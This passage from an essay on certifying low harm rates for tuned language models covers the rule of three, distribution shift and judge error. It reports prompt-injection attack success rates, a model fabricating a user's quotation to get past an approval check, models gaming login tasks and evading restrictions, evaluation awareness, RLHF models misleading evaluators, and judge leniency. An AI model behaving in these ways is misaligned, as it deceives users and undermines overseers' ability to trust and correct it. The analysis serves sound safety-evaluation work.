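Suppose only 1 percent of the tuned policy's answers are off support and the covered ones still average 0.8. The policy's value then lies between 0.792 and 0.802. If the base model averages 0.7, tuning has certainly helped.

The data that are enough to settle the average are not enough to certify a low harm rate. By Manski's result for the probability of an event, if 1 percent of answers are uncovered and covered answers are never harmful, the harm rate can still be anything from 0 to 1 percent. The certificate about drug doses needed a rate below one in 1,000, and the actual rate could be up to ten times that limit. To certify one in 1,000 this way, at most 0.1 percent of answers could be uncovered, even if every covered answer were known to be safe.

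When 1 percent of answers are uncovered, their effect on the average also depends on the range of rewards. If an uncovered answer can score as low as $-1{,}000$ on this scale, the average can fall by about 10. If nobody knows how low it can score, no lower limit can be put on the average. The median hardly moves, because it must lie between the 49.5th and 50.5th percentiles of the covered answers. A developer could therefore know the median very precisely without knowing how bad the worst 1 percent of answers are.

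### Testing the tuned policy itself

These difficulties arise because the evidence concerns other responses. Once the tuned policy exists, a developer can simply sample from it and have people judge the results. If each answer is harmful with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest harm rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test:

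$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 harmless answers, one can be 95 percent confident that the harm rate is below one in 1,000. A single failure in 3,000 raises that bound to about one in 630.

Neither the base model nor the feedback distribution appears in the formula. In the running example, estimating the tuned policy's win rate to a standard error of 0.05 took about 96 million comparisons with old labels. With fresh samples from the tuned policy, it takes about 80. Tuning has made the rare response common, so 1,000 answers from the tuned policy contain about 770 examples of it. Getting that many from the base model would take 770 million answers.

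Human judgments of the new policy's own answers are the best evidence a developer can get about most new behavior, but they aren't offline feedback, because the policy didn't exist when the original comparisons were made.

### Where the rule of three stops working

The rule applies to the distribution of prompts in the test. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000 of that distribution and always leads to a harmful answer. A test with 3,000 prompts will include none of these prompts 74 percent of the time. The resulting certificate that the harm rate is below one in 1,000 is true for that distribution. But if a new product makes that kind of prompt 5 percent of the traffic, the harm rate rises to at least 5 percent.

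Attackers change the prompts deliberately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards, describes tests in which an automated attacker hides instructions in material that a coding agent reads. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without Anthropic's extra defenses, one version of the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.3 percent of attempts, and a version trained for longer succeeded in 56.9 percent on the same scenarios. The difference came from the attacker, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real attacks because real attackers can't usually practice on their exact target.

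These tests also show why a certificate has to define the system it covers. Anthropic's safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model, and all the stronger attacker's successes came from requests that the older model answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack, but customers get the whole system, including the older model. The rule of three would put Fable 5.1's rate of successful attacks below about 0.1 percent. However, the requests came from only 40 scenarios and had already passed through the classifiers, so they aren't independent draws from what future attackers will send.

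When developers repeatedly test a model and fix what they find, the chance grows that some version passes by luck. A version whose harm rate is exactly $3/n$ passes a test of $n$ prompts 5 percent of the time, so if a developer tests 20 such versions, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. Developers can correct for this by using fresh prompts for each version and allowing only a 0.25 percent chance of error in each test, which raises the bound only from $3/n$ to $6/n$. Reusing the same prompts is worse, because a fix may work only on those prompts.

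Ruling out very rare harms takes a very large number of tests. Bounding the rate of a harm at one in a million answers takes three million harmless answers, and a model that gives a billion answers could still cause 1,000 harms within that bound. In Anthropic's automated audit, another AI model probes the new model in about 4,100 sessions, using some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. An audit of this size has about a two-thirds chance of missing a behavior that occurs in one session in 10,000. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare to detect in any feasible number of sessions and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioral tests.

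Scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior make it much easier to find. If they make a failure 100 times as likely, 4,100 sessions can find what would otherwise take 410,000. But the failure rate in these scenarios differs from the rate in ordinary use, so it can't be used directly in a certificate. Monitoring real use also helps. Anthropic looked at its own staff's sessions with Fable 5.1 and found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. In one case, the model made up a quotation from the user to get past a check that required the user's approval.

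Measuring how often long tasks go wrong requires testing whole tasks, not just single actions. If 3,000 separate actions are all harmless, the harm rate per action is probably below 0.1 percent, but at a rate close to that, a 500-action task could still go wrong about 39 percent of the time. Running 3,000 eight-hour tasks takes 24,000 hours, and someone has to inspect the results. Anthropic lists very long sessions and work among several AI agents as potential blind spots of its audit.

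A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the internal activity of the later Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of audit transcripts scored high enough to mean that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. If 43 percent of 3,000 test sessions had to be discarded for this reason, 1,710 would remain, and the bound would loosen from one in 1,000 to one in 570. That bound also assumes the remaining sessions are typical, which they may not be, since the most tempting opportunities for harm are plausibly also the easiest tests to recognize.

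### Whether the judges are right about new answers

Every one of these tests requires someone to recognize a bad answer. Suppose judges catch only a share $s$ of the failures. After $n$ trials with none flagged, the rule of three limits the rate of failures that judges would catch, so the limit on all failures is

$$\frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

If judges catch only half of the unsafe doses, the bound doubles. If they always miss a certain kind of unsafe dose, a clean test gives no bound on that kind.

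Judges who did well on the base model's answers may do worse on the tuned model's, because tuning favors whatever earns approval. Suppose 60 percent of the base model's answers are correct, and judges approve 80 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 56 percent. If tuning only makes the answers more persuasive, so that judges approve 90 percent of the correct ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones, approval rises to 78 percent while the share of correct answers stays at 60 percent.

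*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early study of this problem, found that in question answering and programming, training on an imperfect reward caused models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the models were wrong. To check whether the imperfect reward was to blame, the researchers also trained models on the true reward, which was given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the true reward gave no credit for good explanations, so the models' explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "unsure".

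Human approval was therefore a poor measure of correctness under both rewards. Evaluators who relied on it to certify models could pass one that had learned to persuade and fail one that had learned to be right. The models in this study are old, but that doesn't reassure me, because a more capable model can presumably write a more convincing wrong answer.

A developer can estimate $s$ by planting answers with known errors among the answers judges see. If judges catch 90 of 100 planted errors, $s$ is about 0.9 and the bound rises only to $3.3/n$. This works if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own, which is doubtful when people wrote the planted errors and tuning selected for model errors that judges miss.

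AI models now routinely help with such judging. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, scored every session on several dozen dimensions, while experts read hundreds of transcripts. One session may contain dozens of conversations, so people could hardly have read everything. But an AI judge has its own value of $s$, and it may share blind spots with a model from the same company. Anthropic checks for one such problem, leniency toward Claude, by telling a model that Claude wrote the transcript it is grading. Mythos 5.1, which was not the judge in its own audit, was slightly more lenient when told this, the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show the bias. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

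### What evidence developers publish

Anthropic's card relies mainly on direct testing. Unless otherwise noted, its evaluations use the final snapshot, which is the model at the end of training. The evidence listed for its alignment assessment includes fixed tests, the interactive audit, analysis of the model's internal activity, a review of training episodes, monitoring of internal use and reports from outside testers, but not reward model scores.

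An episode in the card shows the risk of relying on an older model's behavior. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, so they rewarded guessing. Anthropic had checked its training tasks for such flaws, but partly with older, less capable models that didn't find some of the tricks. When it built a new test from tasks that did not have this flaw in training, every released Claude model tried to guess the login details in every run. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the restrictions in about 20 percent of runs.

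Outside testers don't always get the final model. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI, published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but the observations date from September 23 and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". If a later version behaves differently on at most a share $t$ of prompts, its harm rate can exceed the earlier version's by at most $t$. So if $t$ is 1 percent, a bound of 0.1 percent on the early version gives a bound of 1.1 percent on the later one. Unless the two versions are nearly identical, testing again is easier than arguing that the old bound still applies.

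METR's evaluations also address a different question, which is how much the models could speed up AI research. METR states in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 that it doesn't assess the model's alignment (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few of its own tests over ten business days (METR, 2026). Such work can measure a model's capabilities, but a harm rate depends on how the model behaves in ordinary use.

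Anthropic doesn't present its audit scores as harm rates either. It says their absolute values partly reflect the choice of scenarios and the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The scores support the claim that Mythos 5.1 behaves slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5, at least in these scenarios. The card describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in words, as a judgment. Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made the company less certain.

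Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the assessments of Mythos 5.2's risk categories "a function of vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good and agrees that the model falls short of the second biological threshold, but wants to know what score would have crossed it.
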